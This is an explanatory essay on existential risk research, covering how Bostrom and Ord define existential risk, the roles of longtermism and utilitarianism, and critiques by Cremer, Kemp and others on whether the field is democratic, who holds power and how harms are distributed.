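# Democracy, Power and Funding in Existential Risk Research

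## What existential risk research is and who does it

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers, many of whom call the field existential risk studies, try to identify such dangers, trace their causes, work out what is morally at stake and find ways to prevent them. The organised field is a little over twenty years old, and most of its researchers work at a handful of institutes in Britain and the United States.

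Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that existential risk research ties a matter affecting all of humanity to the beliefs of a small and powerful minority. Both worked in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The field's defenders hold that the dangers are grave and neglected, so work on them does an unusual amount of good.

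### Defining existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its first standard definition in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002). The paper sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each one. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom classed the thinning of the ozone layer as global and endurable. He called risks that are both global and terminal "existential", and defined them as risks whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

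Bostrom's "terminal" category includes survival in an irreversibly crippled state, so an existential disaster need not kill everyone. He classes as "endurable", for example, a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because he thinks humanity could eventually recover from either.

Bostrom revised the definition in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk was now one that threatened the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". The word "premature" was added because, as Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe will eventually make extinction certain, so only early extinction can be avoided. "Desirable", also new, makes explicit that somebody has to judge which futures are worth having.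 Bostrom's own standard in 2013 was "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. By that standard, a humanity that survives for ages but stops advancing has suffered an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp object to this implication.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk more briefly, as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation continues in a terrible form. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes that Ord also leaves room for the value of animals, the environment and whatever species might succeed ours. His definition does not use technology as the standard, but it still requires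 deciding what "potential" consists of. Greaves suggests, without claiming a proof, that on the best understanding of the word, a loss of potential is the same as a loss of expected value, a term explained below.

Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers any risk of very large worldwide loss of life, whether or not humanity recovers. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) count an influenza pandemic that kills ten million people as a global catastrophe and an earthquake that kills ten thousand as too small, and they deliberately leave the threshold between the two vague. They list the Spanish flu as a past global catastrophe, but it was not an existential one because humanity recovered. A pandemic would be existential if it killed everyone, or if it left a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returned, which is one of the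 cases Greaves lists.

Bostrom and Cirkovic write that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a lesser one depends "very sensitively" on contested questions of value, above all how much weight to give to people who might live in the future. Much of the disagreement over the field begins with these questions.

### The moral vocabulary

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, counting people who are yet to exist. Adding happy people to the world therefore improves it, just as making existing people happier does. In their history of the field in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), SJ Beard and Emile Torres trace what this implies about extinction to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought extinction would be the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian standpoint. They also report a well-known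 reply from the philosopher Jan Narveson that utilitarians should want to make people happy and be neutral about making happy people. If Narveson is right, the people who never get to exist are no loss, and total utilitarians lose most of their reason for treating extinction as especially bad.

Expected value is the arithmetic that turns such views into priorities. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live if humanity never leaves Earth, a low-end estimate that Cremer and Kemp cite. A policy that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save

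10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup>

lives in expectation, which is ten billion, more than the number of people now alive. A vaccination programme certain to save a million people would score ten thousand times lower. Nearly all the work in this sum comes from the enormous first number, and nobody can measure that. Effective altruists themselves have worried about a puzzle with the same structure, "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises astronomical amounts of well-being in return for a favour. He is almost certainly lying, but a large enough promise outweighs any small probability, and the arithmetic recommends compliance.

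Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the further view that long-term effects matter most in many important choices. An ordinary longtermist can think that a government should spend some of its budget on future generations and most of it on people alive today. A strong longtermist choosing between a hospital and a measure against extinction will usually decide based on the effects on the far future. Nick Beckstead, Peter Singer and Matt Wage expressed the underlying idea when they wrote that the billions of painful deaths in a human extinction would be very bad, but that the absence of all later generations would be far worse.

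Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable to use technology to move beyond present human limits, such as those on lifespan, intelligence and the capacity for pleasure. It was part of the concept of existential risk from the start. In 2002, Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. He defined the other three in relation to a posthuman future. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. In a "shriek", it attains only a narrow and disappointing kind of posthumanity. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value.

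Cremer and Kemp call research that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism the "techno-utopian approach", though many of the people this label describes do not use it. They offer it as an ideal type, which particular authors fit more or less closely. Someone who holds none of these three views can still be concerned about extinction and want very much to prevent a nuclear war, for example.

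### From a few papers to a field

People feared the end of humanity long before anyone had a name for the risk. In 1826 Mary Shelley published a novel about the last man alive. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Scientists like Sagan mostly studied one hazard at a time, whereas Bostrom grouped the hazards together and judged them by the future that humanity would lose.

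Bostrom was at Yale University when the 2002 paper appeared. In 2003 he published *Astronomical Waste*, which estimated how many lives a spacefaring civilisation could support, and in 2005 he founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Its counterpart in the San Francisco Bay Area was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded as the Singularity Institute. The "Singularity" is a hoped-for period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both transhumanists, and the technologies they feared were largely the ones they had placed their hopes in. They therefore asked how to develop these technologies safely, whereas others had proposed giving some of them up.

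Beard and Torres call this the first of three waves. Effective altruism drove the second. This movement uses evidence and reasoning to find the most beneficial ways to give and work, and it first focused on helping the poor. Ord founded Giving What We Can in 2009, while working on global health and poverty. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to wherever they think it can do the most good, according to Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*. Effective altruists compare causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and some concluded that the long-term future did well on all three. This method need not favour the most probable catastrophe. It led many longtermists to the safety of artificial intelligence partly because so few others were working on it, whereas climate change already had plenty of attention.

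The movement brought recruits, money and institutions. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in Cambridge in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in the United States in 2014, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. The philosopher Hilary Greaves founded the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford in 2018 to apply philosophy and economics to choosing between causes.

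The third wave began in the late 2010s, when ecologists, lawyers, disaster researchers and others joined the field. Many of them had no interest in transhumanism or utilitarian ethics, and a few were hostile to both. They tended to study weaknesses in society as well as the hazards that strike it. An earthquake, for example, is a hazard, but it usually kills people only when their buildings are prone to collapse (a vulnerability) and stand where earthquakes happen (an exposure).

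Researchers disagree about how far this last group has changed the field. Beard and Torres, whose history stops in 2020, describe a subject that is diversifying and maturing. Cremer and Kemp saw no coherent alternative to the founding approach and cited citation counts as support. By May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper that proposed a different framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and the older papers did have sixteen and five more years, respectively, to collect citations. The counts still suggest that a newcomer would have met Bostrom's definitions first.

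### What the researchers produce, and whom they advise

Much of the research is conceptual, such as definitions, classifications of risks and arguments about what is at stake. Some is numerical, with researchers surveying experts, building simple causal models or stating their own best guess at a probability. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that civilisation would survive the century at perhaps 50 per cent. Beard and Torres consider this figure of little scientific value, even though it drew attention to the subject. Other work is closer to ordinary policy research. The chapters that Beard and Hobson collected include a scan of twenty emerging issues in bioengineering, a dataset on how long states last, a map of volcanoes near vital trade routes and factories, and a study of how British policy-making might represent future generations. The best-known popular books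 include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*.

The audience for existential risk research includes governments and international bodies. The Future of Humanity Institute announced a seven-page piece by Ord on existential risk in the United Nations' Human Development Report. *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (Ord 2022) appeared in the 2021/2022 edition. Cremer and Kemp add that the field's ideas have entered reports setting out the UN Secretary-General's vision. Andy Fitch, introducing an interview with Ord, names the World Health Organization, the World Bank, the World Economic Forum and the British Prime Minister's Office and Cabinet Office among the bodies Ord has advised, but Times Higher Education connects his advice to the World Health Organization and Downing Street with his work on health and poverty. Such access may help a researcher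 to be heard on existential risk later, but it does not prove that those bodies took advice on it.

### Three groups that overlap

Existential risk researchers are defined by what they study, longtermists by a moral belief, and effective altruists by belonging to a movement with a method for choosing causes. Critics and defenders often write as if the three groups were the same people.

Many people belong to only one of these groups. An effective altruist may give only to malaria prevention or the campaign against factory farming and never think about the far future. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher who writes on catastrophic risk, thinks an existential catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to people living through it, so she does not share the longtermist's main reason for studying the subject. A longtermist might spend a career on political institutions or the philosophy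 of future generations without ever assessing a hazard. Ord belongs to all three groups, but he was donating to help people with easily preventable diseases before he turned most of his attention to extinction.

The confusion is understandable. Beard and Torres judged that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. They give no count, and their impression dates from around 2020. Even if they are right, objections to longtermism don't necessarily apply to research on pandemics, and a good argument for that research doesn't vindicate the movement that funds some of it.

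Once the groups are separated, the dispute comes down to three questions. The first is whose values guide the work. A few philosophers wrote the definitions above, each of which depends on a judgement about what humanity's potential is. The second is who bears the risks and the remedies. Famines and pandemics harm some people more than others, and so may the surveillance or emergency powers that governments adopt to prevent them. The third is who controls the money. Much of it comes from a small number of very rich donors, whose grants also supported the Oxford institute where Cremer was working when she and Kemp wrote their criticism.

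## The argument that the field's values are unrepresentative

Cremer and Kemp think the study of human extinction is valuable and overdue, but they object to how much the field relies on utilitarianism, longtermism and transhumanism. They do not try to refute these views. In its strongest form, their argument runs as follows. Which events count as existential risks depends on which futures are worth having. In the field's best-known definitions, that judgment rests on a moral outlook that few people hold. Nobody knows whether the outlook is correct, yet it affects which dangers researchers study and which remedies they recommend to governments, and everyone would have to live with the results. Researchers should therefore stop relying on it alone, state their moral assumptions openly, and let a much wider range of people judge which risks are worth running.

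This argument could hold even if the field's outlook is true. A philosopher who showed that total utilitarianism was the best theory available would still have to explain why people who reject it should bear risks because of it.

### Three beliefs and an ideal type

The three pillars of the techno-utopian approach fit together. Transhumanists hope for better lives in posthuman form, perhaps as digital minds, total utilitarians add up the value of every such life, and strong longtermists base many of today's choices on that total. According to Cremer and Kemp, the combination leads to three claims: a technologically mature future could contain enormous value, failing to achieve it would be an existential catastrophe, and we have an overwhelming obligation to prevent that failure, by exceptional measures if necessary.

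One of the estimates they cite from Bostrom is 10<sup>58</sup> happy simulated lives, which assumes that our descendants spread widely through space and turn the matter they find into computers. The figure only matters to someone who accepts most of the views that go with it. Anyone who doubts that a simulated mind can be happy will discount nearly all of those lives. Someone who sees no loss in a person's never being born can accept the estimate and still think it unimportant. Others may agree that such a future would be splendid but deny that people alive now owe it very much.

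Cremer and Kemp compare their ideal type to capitalism, which economists can discuss in general even though no two capitalist countries have the same institutions. This lets them criticise a pattern of reasoning without attributing every part of it to every author. But they say in a note that their objections apply to a publication only to the extent that it relies on the element in question, so they barely apply to a paper on vaccine stockpiles that quotes Bostrom's definition in its opening paragraph and never uses it again.

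### How a good society becomes a catastrophe

Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without any major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp regard this implication as a sign of how unusual the underlying values are.

Bostrom takes desirable development to mean reaching technological maturity and staying there. He lists four ways humanity might fail: it dies out before reaching maturity; it survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off; it reaches maturity in an irredeemably flawed form; or it reaches maturity and is then ruined. The billion-year society has levelled off, so it belongs on the same list as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Bostrom had acknowledged something similar in 2002, when he wrote that, under his definition,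 a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself count as an existential disaster.

Cremer and Kemp go further and say that the definition equates the two outcomes morally. A defender could reply that two things can belong to one category without being equally bad, and that any total utilitarian would much prefer a billion good years to none. This is true, but the arithmetic is kinder to the critics than it first appears. If ten billion people are born in each century for a billion years, the society will contain

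10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup>

lives. Next to a possible 10<sup>58</sup>, that is one part in 10<sup>41</sup>. Someone who works with these numbers, and treats a simulated life as worth at least as much as an ordinary one, will find that extinction and permanent stagnation destroy practically the same share of humanity's potential. Reducing the probability of either by one percentage point, in favour of the full 10<sup>58</sup> lives, would have practically the same expected value.

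The definition also covers whatever might succeed human beings, since Bostrom wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life". If posthumans replaced *Homo sapiens*, our species could disappear without an existential catastrophe. Yet Bostrom held that permanently ruling out such a transformation "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Cremer and Kemp think that ruling it out is a different subject from human extinction and that researchers should not study both under one name. They add that existing humans, unlike posthumans, can be asked what future they would like.

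### Ord's definition and the Long Reflection

Ord's 2020 definition leaves out technological maturity. He takes humanity's potential to be the whole set of futures open to it and does not require readers to agree on which is best. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a minimum, a condition he calls "existential security", and then undertake a "Long Reflection", a patient, collective discussion of what its potential really is. The proposal suits anyone who is unsure about ethics, because extinction would close off every option, including changing one's mind.

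Cremer and Kemp reply that putting existential security before the Long Reflection cannot work, because people must know what their potential is before they can identify threats to it. Until people have held the Long Reflection, they do not know which losses would be existential, so they could not tell whether they had reached existential security.

The objection is too broad when stated so generally, because a rough idea of humanity's potential is enough for dealing with some dangers. A family can protect its house from a hurricane without first deciding how to use every room. Cremer and Kemp recognise this problem and grant that almost no one would want to live in a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good futures at once.

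The objection is much stronger when applied to dystopias. Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so he needs some way to tell a dystopia from a society whose values he dislikes. Keeping every option open is not enough, because a permanent tyranny is also an option, and presumably not one he wants to preserve. Someone has to make a moral judgement about which options are good. Ord also warns of "desired dystopias", which people choose because ideology or manipulation has corrupted their judgement. Cremer and Kemp note that one of his examples is a world that decides to "completely renounce further technological progress". A person who values simplicity or harmony with nature might consider that decision wise. Ord may have good reasons for his view, but he has reached it before the Long Reflection has begun.

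Choices between values also arise on the way to safety. The COVID-19 pandemic divided people with different ideas of a good society, even though it was far smaller than the disasters that existential risk researchers study. A transhumanist may regard slower technological progress as a danger, while others worry about speeding it up. Ord writes that if we reach safety "we will have time to think", and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. By then, governments and researchers will have made many choices that are difficult to reverse.

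Cremer and Kemp also complain that neutral wording can conceal values without removing them. Bostrom openly included technological maturity in his account, so readers can object to it. An author who uses terms such as "potential" and "expected value" has to supply their own values, perhaps without realising it. Cremer and Kemp find signs of this in *The Precipice*, where Ord devotes much of the last chapter to transhumanist expansion into space and counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. They say he never explains why humanity needs farming, cities or writing to fulfil its potential.

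Ord's treatment of collapse is stronger evidence than his chapter on space, because it affects which outcomes he counts as catastrophes. The chapter on space shows only what he hopes for, and a person who hopes for starships can still assess the risk from asteroids impartially. Even so, a collapse back to foraging would kill most people now alive, since foraging could not feed billions, and a person doesn't have to be a transhumanist to call that a disaster. Only the further claim that it would also be a catastrophe for the survivors' descendants to live as foragers forever depends on a particular idea of humanity's potential.

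The abstract definitions are also hard to apply. Cremer and Kemp found no settled answers to how much of humanity's potential has to be lost, how sure a researcher must be that the loss is permanent, or how probable an event has to be before it counts as a risk. Two careful people could use the same definition, arrive at different lists of existential risks, and have no agreed way to find out who was wrong.

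### From "unrepresentative" to "risky"

An unusual view may be correct, and Cremer and Kemp say themselves that how representative a view is tells us nothing about whether it is right. They still think it risky to rely on this one exclusively. To get there they seem to need five premises:

1. The most influential work on existential risk relies on the techno-utopian approach.
2. Few people share the values behind that approach.
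3. Nobody knows which moral view is correct.
4. Which outcomes count as risks, and which remedies are acceptable, depends partly on the moral view one starts from.
5. Researchers influence policies whose costs and dangers fall on everyone.

The conclusion is that one minority view should not settle which risks everybody runs.

The argument rests mainly on moral uncertainty and the dependence of risk on values. If the techno-utopian approach is wrong, and researchers use it both to identify dangers and to judge remedies, the error will pass into policy unchecked by any rival view. This reasoning does not depend on the approach being rare. Even if nine people in ten were total utilitarians, it would be imprudent to rely on total utilitarianism alone while its truth was in doubt.

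The rarity of the field's values matters to a separate charge, that the arrangement is undemocratic. Someone who has to bear a danger for a goal she rejects has a complaint even if the goal later turns out to be good, and the fewer people share the goal, the more people have that complaint. Cremer and Kemp combine the two charges when they describe tying humanity's future to a niche belief system as "undemocratic and philosophically tenuous". The argument is easier to assess if the charges are separated, because someone could accept one and reject the other.

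One could perhaps treat widespread disagreement with the field's values as evidence that the experts have missed something. Cremer and Kemp come close to this when they say that experts need strong arguments to dismiss the public's moral intuitions. But they would then have to show that those intuitions are a fairly reliable guide to what is right. They do argue that diverse groups make better decisions than homogeneous ones, but that is a claim about democratic procedures and needs its own evidence. They mainly infer that the field's values are rare, and support the inference with a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

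Cremer and Kemp defend the premise about influence against the objection that these people are scholars and make no decisions. They reply that many of these scholars deliberately seek influence and are getting it. Boris Johnson referred to Ord and existential risk while he was British prime minister, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has carried advice from prominent researchers into the British government. Advisers have much less power than decision-makers, but the argument only requires that their advice sometimes makes a difference.

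Cremer and Kemp use artificial intelligence to illustrate the link between values and remedies. In *The Precipice*, Ord ranks AI as the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years, yet he recommends research into making advanced systems safe rather than delaying them, stopping them or putting them under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp observe that the field's researchers are often more willing to restrict dangerous work in biology. They wonder whether this is because advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future, whereas experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. They also mention that researchers may think a ban would be more feasible in biology. Someone with no interest in a posthuman future might favour safety research because he believes that nobody can stop the technology. Ord's recommendation is therefore consistent with techno-utopian values,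 but it does not show that those values produced it.

Moral uncertainty itself turns out to be an awkward ally for the critics. Philosophers close to the field have developed methods for acting under it, and Cremer and Kemp welcome this work while doubting that it solves the problem. One method treats moral theories rather like scientific hypotheses. You multiply the value that each theory gives to an action by your confidence in the theory, and then add up the results. Take again the policy that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. A total utilitarian credits it with 10<sup>10</sup> lives in expectation, while someone who counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive credits it with about 8,000. If *p* is your confidence in total utilitarianism, and you divide your remaining confidence entirely in favour of the other view, the policy scores

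*p* × 10<sup>10</sup> + (1 − *p*) × 8,000.

A vaccination programme certain to save a million people scores a million on both views. The extinction policy overtakes it once *p* passes roughly one in ten thousand. A person who is 99.9 per cent sure that total utilitarianism is false would therefore have to choose as a total utilitarian would. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2017 paper by Greaves and Ord for the general tendency of total utilitarian views to outweigh the rest once the calculation includes large future populations.

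The sum assumes that a life saved on one theory is worth the same as a life saved on the other, and whether theories can be compared in this way is one of the unsolved problems that Cremer and Kemp list. But if the method is sound, uncertainty about ethics leads back to the view they wanted to restrain. They need another, unstated premise that a moral view should not gain influence merely because it claims that more is at stake. Parliaments work on a similar principle, since a party gets seats according to its votes, however much it believes is at stake in the election. Many people will find the premise reasonable, but it is a substantive position about how to handle moral uncertainty, and the argument depends on it as much as on anything on the list above.

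### Separating the study of risk from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four areas:

- **Extinction ethics:** whether human extinction would be bad, and why.
- **Existential ethics:** which forms of society are better or worse, and so which futures are worth protecting.
- **Catastrophic risk:** what contributes to global catastrophes, and how probable they are.
- **Extinction risk:** what contributes to human extinction, including global catastrophes, and how probable it is.

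The two kinds of ethics are mostly work for philosophers, while the two kinds of risk are better suited to scientific analysis. A researcher who wanted to use the term *existential* risk would first have to defend a position in existential ethics.

The few substantive changes in the 2024 book chapter concern this proposal. Cremer and Kemp now say explicitly that existential ethics includes how societies should be structured in the present. They also moved from a footnote to the main text their suggestion that it may be easier to start with dystopias that most theories of value reject than to look for a shared account of human potential. They reprinted the rest of the paper almost word for word, but replaced the abstract with a list of highlights that gives more prominence to the charge that the techno-utopian approach serves the interests of elites who are adding to the danger.

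An asteroid strike is the easiest case in which to separate the study of catastrophic and extinction risk from extinction ethics. Astronomers can estimate how often objects of a given size hit the Earth, and other scientists can work out what the dust would do to harvests and whether anyone would survive. This is the study of risk, and a utilitarian and a Catholic could do the calculations together. Extinction ethics asks why the end of humanity would be bad, and people who would all want to deflect the asteroid give different answers. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose work Cremer and Kemp cite, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, and gives no weight to the billions who would never be born. Others think that humanity has value in itself, which is a reason for it to survive but not for it to become as numerous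 as possible.

Technological stagnation is mainly a question for existential ethics, because it need not kill anybody, and whether it would be a tragedy depends on what one wants from the future. But it also raises an empirical question. Ord claims that ending technological progress would ensure our destruction by natural hazards, and that claim doesn't depend on valuing posthumans. His best guess, as Cremer and Kemp report it, is that natural extinction risk is between zero and 0.05 per cent per century. At the top of that range, a society that remained as exposed as we are would have an even chance of lasting about 140,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a billion. To last a billion years, a society would therefore probably need some defence against asteroids and supervolcanoes. Cremer and Kemp see no reason why building such defences would require humanity to develop every other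 technology too. Engineers and geologists can investigate that regardless of what they want from the future.

A stable worldwide dictatorship is the hardest of the three. Scholars can study how such a regime might arise, how long it might last, and whether it would make war or famine more likely, and the last of these falls under catastrophic risk. But if the regime lasted for ever and caused no mass deaths, its badness would be a matter for existential ethics alone. A science that recorded only deaths would leave it out, which many people would think a serious omission. The advice to start with widely rejected dystopias is a partial remedy, since it would bring permanent tyranny back in with broad agreement. It would also bring back a category very like existential risk, though narrower than Bostrom's.

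The separation cannot be complete. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and that nobody can judge whether a preventive measure is proportionate without some existential ethics. Still, separate estimates for extinction and other existential catastrophes would make misreporting less likely. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of human extinction, although his figure also covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia.

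### Whether the approach exists, and how much it matters

A defender of the field can object that the techno-utopian approach lumps together authors who disagree. Ord dropped Bostrom's standard of technological maturity. Bostrom dismissed much ordinary philanthropy as "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", while Ord would spend some resources on smaller catastrophes because they can make existential ones more likely. Ord also appeals to obligations between generations and to the virtues of a civilisation, neither of which a total utilitarian needs. Calling the approach an ideal type fairly answers the charge of misquoting people, but it cannot show that a particular book contains a particular fault. That requires checking each book, as Cremer and Kemp do in some detail for *The Precipice* and much more briefly for the rest of the literature.

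The objection also applies to the premise that the approach dominates the field. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on Bostrom's citation counts, but scholars also cite papers they reject, and *Democratising Risk* itself cites both of the papers whose citations it counts. Their list of famous books is better evidence, since *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* have introduced many readers to the subject. But it supports only the claim that techno-utopian ideas are prominent, which is weaker than the claim that the field relies on them exclusively, so the conclusion about risk is weaker to the same degree. The appeal to obligations and virtues helps the defenders only partly. Cremer and Kemp grant that such reasons explain why people of many moral persuasions should worry about extinction, but deny that they support strong longtermism, and call the non-utilitarian case for it weak "for now".

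Defenders can also reply that some futures are bad on nearly every view, as the critics already accept for nuclear winter and extinction. Much of the field's work, such as monitoring asteroids, strengthening defences against engineered pandemics and trying to prevent nuclear war, therefore does not depend on Bostrom's definition. The dispute over values is limited to futures that some people would welcome, remedies that carry their own dangers, and how much to spend. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree widely about spending. The total utilitarian and the person who counts only those now alive would both welcome the one-in-a-million policy, but only the total utilitarian would fund it ahead of the vaccines.

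## The argument that the field overlooks power and distribution

Some critics focus on power rather than representation, because a field that shared the whole world's values could still overlook who creates catastrophic dangers and who would suffer most from them. They argue that talk of "humanity" hides the difference between the people who cause a danger and the people exposed to it, and that a few states, armies and companies produce most of the danger. They also argue that adding up total value leaves out how that value is shared, and that the field's ideas suit the technology elites who act on them. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

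### Who "humanity" is

Security scholars call the thing a security policy protects its "referent object". For national security, this is the state. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed that humankind should be the referent object for man-made threats to human survival, because thinking in terms of national security can make such threats worse. For instance, a government that builds more nuclear warheads to protect its own country adds to the danger for everyone.

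Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome the attempt to say what "security" means in this field, but they deny that "humanity" is a neutral choice of what to secure. People who claimed to speak for humanity or civilisation have often left others out, grouping them with nature as "savages". Treating humanity as a single vulnerable species and a single agent of history obscures large inequalities in who produces extreme risks and who is exposed to them. Somebody also has to decide what humanity is and how to secure it, and that person or government gains a great deal of power. Hobson and Corry fear that policy would then serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

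Nuclear war illustrates the argument. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but the famine after a large nuclear war would reach countries that never had any. Saying that "humanity might destroy itself" is accurate, but it leaves out that most governments have no part in the decision.

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, ask whose world is supposed to be ending. Their subtitle contrasts "white apocalyptic visions" with the futures imagined by Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. If colonisers killed most of a people and took their land, that people's world has already ended. Bostrom's 2002 scheme includes such cases, since he classed genocide as local and terminal, but he built the field around a different category. *Apocalypse from Below* places Mitchell and Chaudhury among green thinkers who believe apocalyptic thinking leads to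 authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis. Political theorists disagree about this, and some have recently defended apocalyptic politics.

The word "humanity" can also be used to criticise the powerful. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, uses it to accuse the liberal international order of maintaining the nuclear order when it should have removed the threat of nuclear war. Sears was likewise trying to move beyond rivalry between states. Hobson and Corry cite the long record of violence committed in the name of civilisation to support their account of what could go wrong, but they do not identify a policy against existential risk that has already gone wrong in this way. Their argument is most useful as a demand that anyone assessing a risk should say who produces it, who is exposed to it and who would control the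 remedy. The last question applies even to an asteroid, which nobody produces, because somebody would control the rocket that deflects it.

### Who produces the danger

Luke Kemp, Cremer's co-author, has tried to answer the question of who produces it. He calls the producers "agents of doom". Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, describes climate change as a tragedy of the elite, and cites these figures:

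- Ten countries account for over 75 per cent of cumulative emissions.
- Six countries and one region of 18 countries hold over three quarters of fossil-fuel reserves.
- The richest 1 per cent of individuals produced 15 per cent of emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the richest 10 per cent produced 52 per cent.
- The richest 1 per cent emit more than twice as much as the poorest half of humanity.

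The last comparison means that the average person in the richest 1 per cent emits more than a hundred times as much as the average person in the poorest half, because the poorest half has fifty times as many people.

Kemp adds that the producers have obstructed the response to climate change. Exxon worked through an industry association from the 1980s to discredit climate science and stop international climate policy, and he says that Exxon and other companies deliberately spread the idea that "we are all to blame" to shift responsibility to consumers. This is probably the best evidence for Hobson and Corry's complaint, because the companies that blurred responsibility also gained from doing so.

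Kemp's figures measure several kinds of concentration, and they do not all assign responsibility to the same people. A country's emissions include those of its poor. The richest tenth of the world in 2015 was more than 700 million people, including much of the middle class of Europe and North America, so it was not the "small, powerful band" he describes. If the richest 1 per cent had emitted nothing, 85 per cent of emissions would have remained. The figures show that responsibility is very unequal, but the claim that a small group is to blame depends more on the history of lobbying, which explains why governments acted so late.

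In an interview in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp extends the argument to nuclear weapons and AI, which he says only a few secretive, rich and powerful groups produce. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, offers some support for his claim about AI. It found that the leading companies had hardly changed in two years: Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the last two with backing from larger firms. The claim fits biology less well. Many laboratories in many countries can work with dangerous pathogens, and a persistent fear in the field is that such work will become cheap enough for a small group with no political power. Kemp's statement that responsibility is concentrated for every man-made catastrophic hazard therefore seems too strong.

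He finds hope in concentration, because a few large companies are easier to regulate than billions of consumers. But those companies are also powerful enough to resist regulation, as his own account of Exxon shows. If he is right, technical advice to the people in charge will not be enough, and a campaign against extinction will involve ordinary political conflict over who may do what.

In *Goliath's curse*, Kemp (2025) grounds this argument in history. He argues that for most of our species' existence, people lived in fluid, egalitarian groups that prevented anyone from ruling permanently. About 12,000 years ago, some groups began to depend on "lootable" resources such as grain. A ruler can see a granary, guard it and take a share, which is much harder with berries or game scattered over a forest. The result was what Kemp calls a Goliath. In *Collapse for the 99%*, Donald describes this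 as a centralising force through which a few people extract wealth from the rest by domination and the threat of violence.

On this account, Goliaths tend to undermine themselves. Kemp told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that societies become unstable once they reach a high level of inequality and hierarchy. In Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), he attributes collapse to imperial overexpansion, environmental depletion, competition among elites and the impoverishment of everyone else, with inequality underlying them. His 2023 chapter describes two similar droughts in the Maya city-state of Caracol. The city got through the first with few signs of breakdown, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to have been that Caracol was unequal and at war during the second drought.

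Inequality and war came to Caracol at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. More generally, nearly all large states have been unequal, including those that lasted for centuries, so inequality can explain which ones fell only if its degree or growth predicts when they fell. Even if the history remains in doubt, inequality belongs in a calculation of catastrophic risk if an unequal society copes worse with the same shock, whether or not one considers inequality unjust.

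According to Donald, Kemp also concludes in the book that past collapses often benefited the 99 per cent, who escaped taxes and forced labour. A historian who recorded only the fall of the rulers, and not what happened to the farmers, would have counted some of these liberations as disasters. Kemp still thinks today's danger is worse, because the next collapse would be global.

### What a total leaves out

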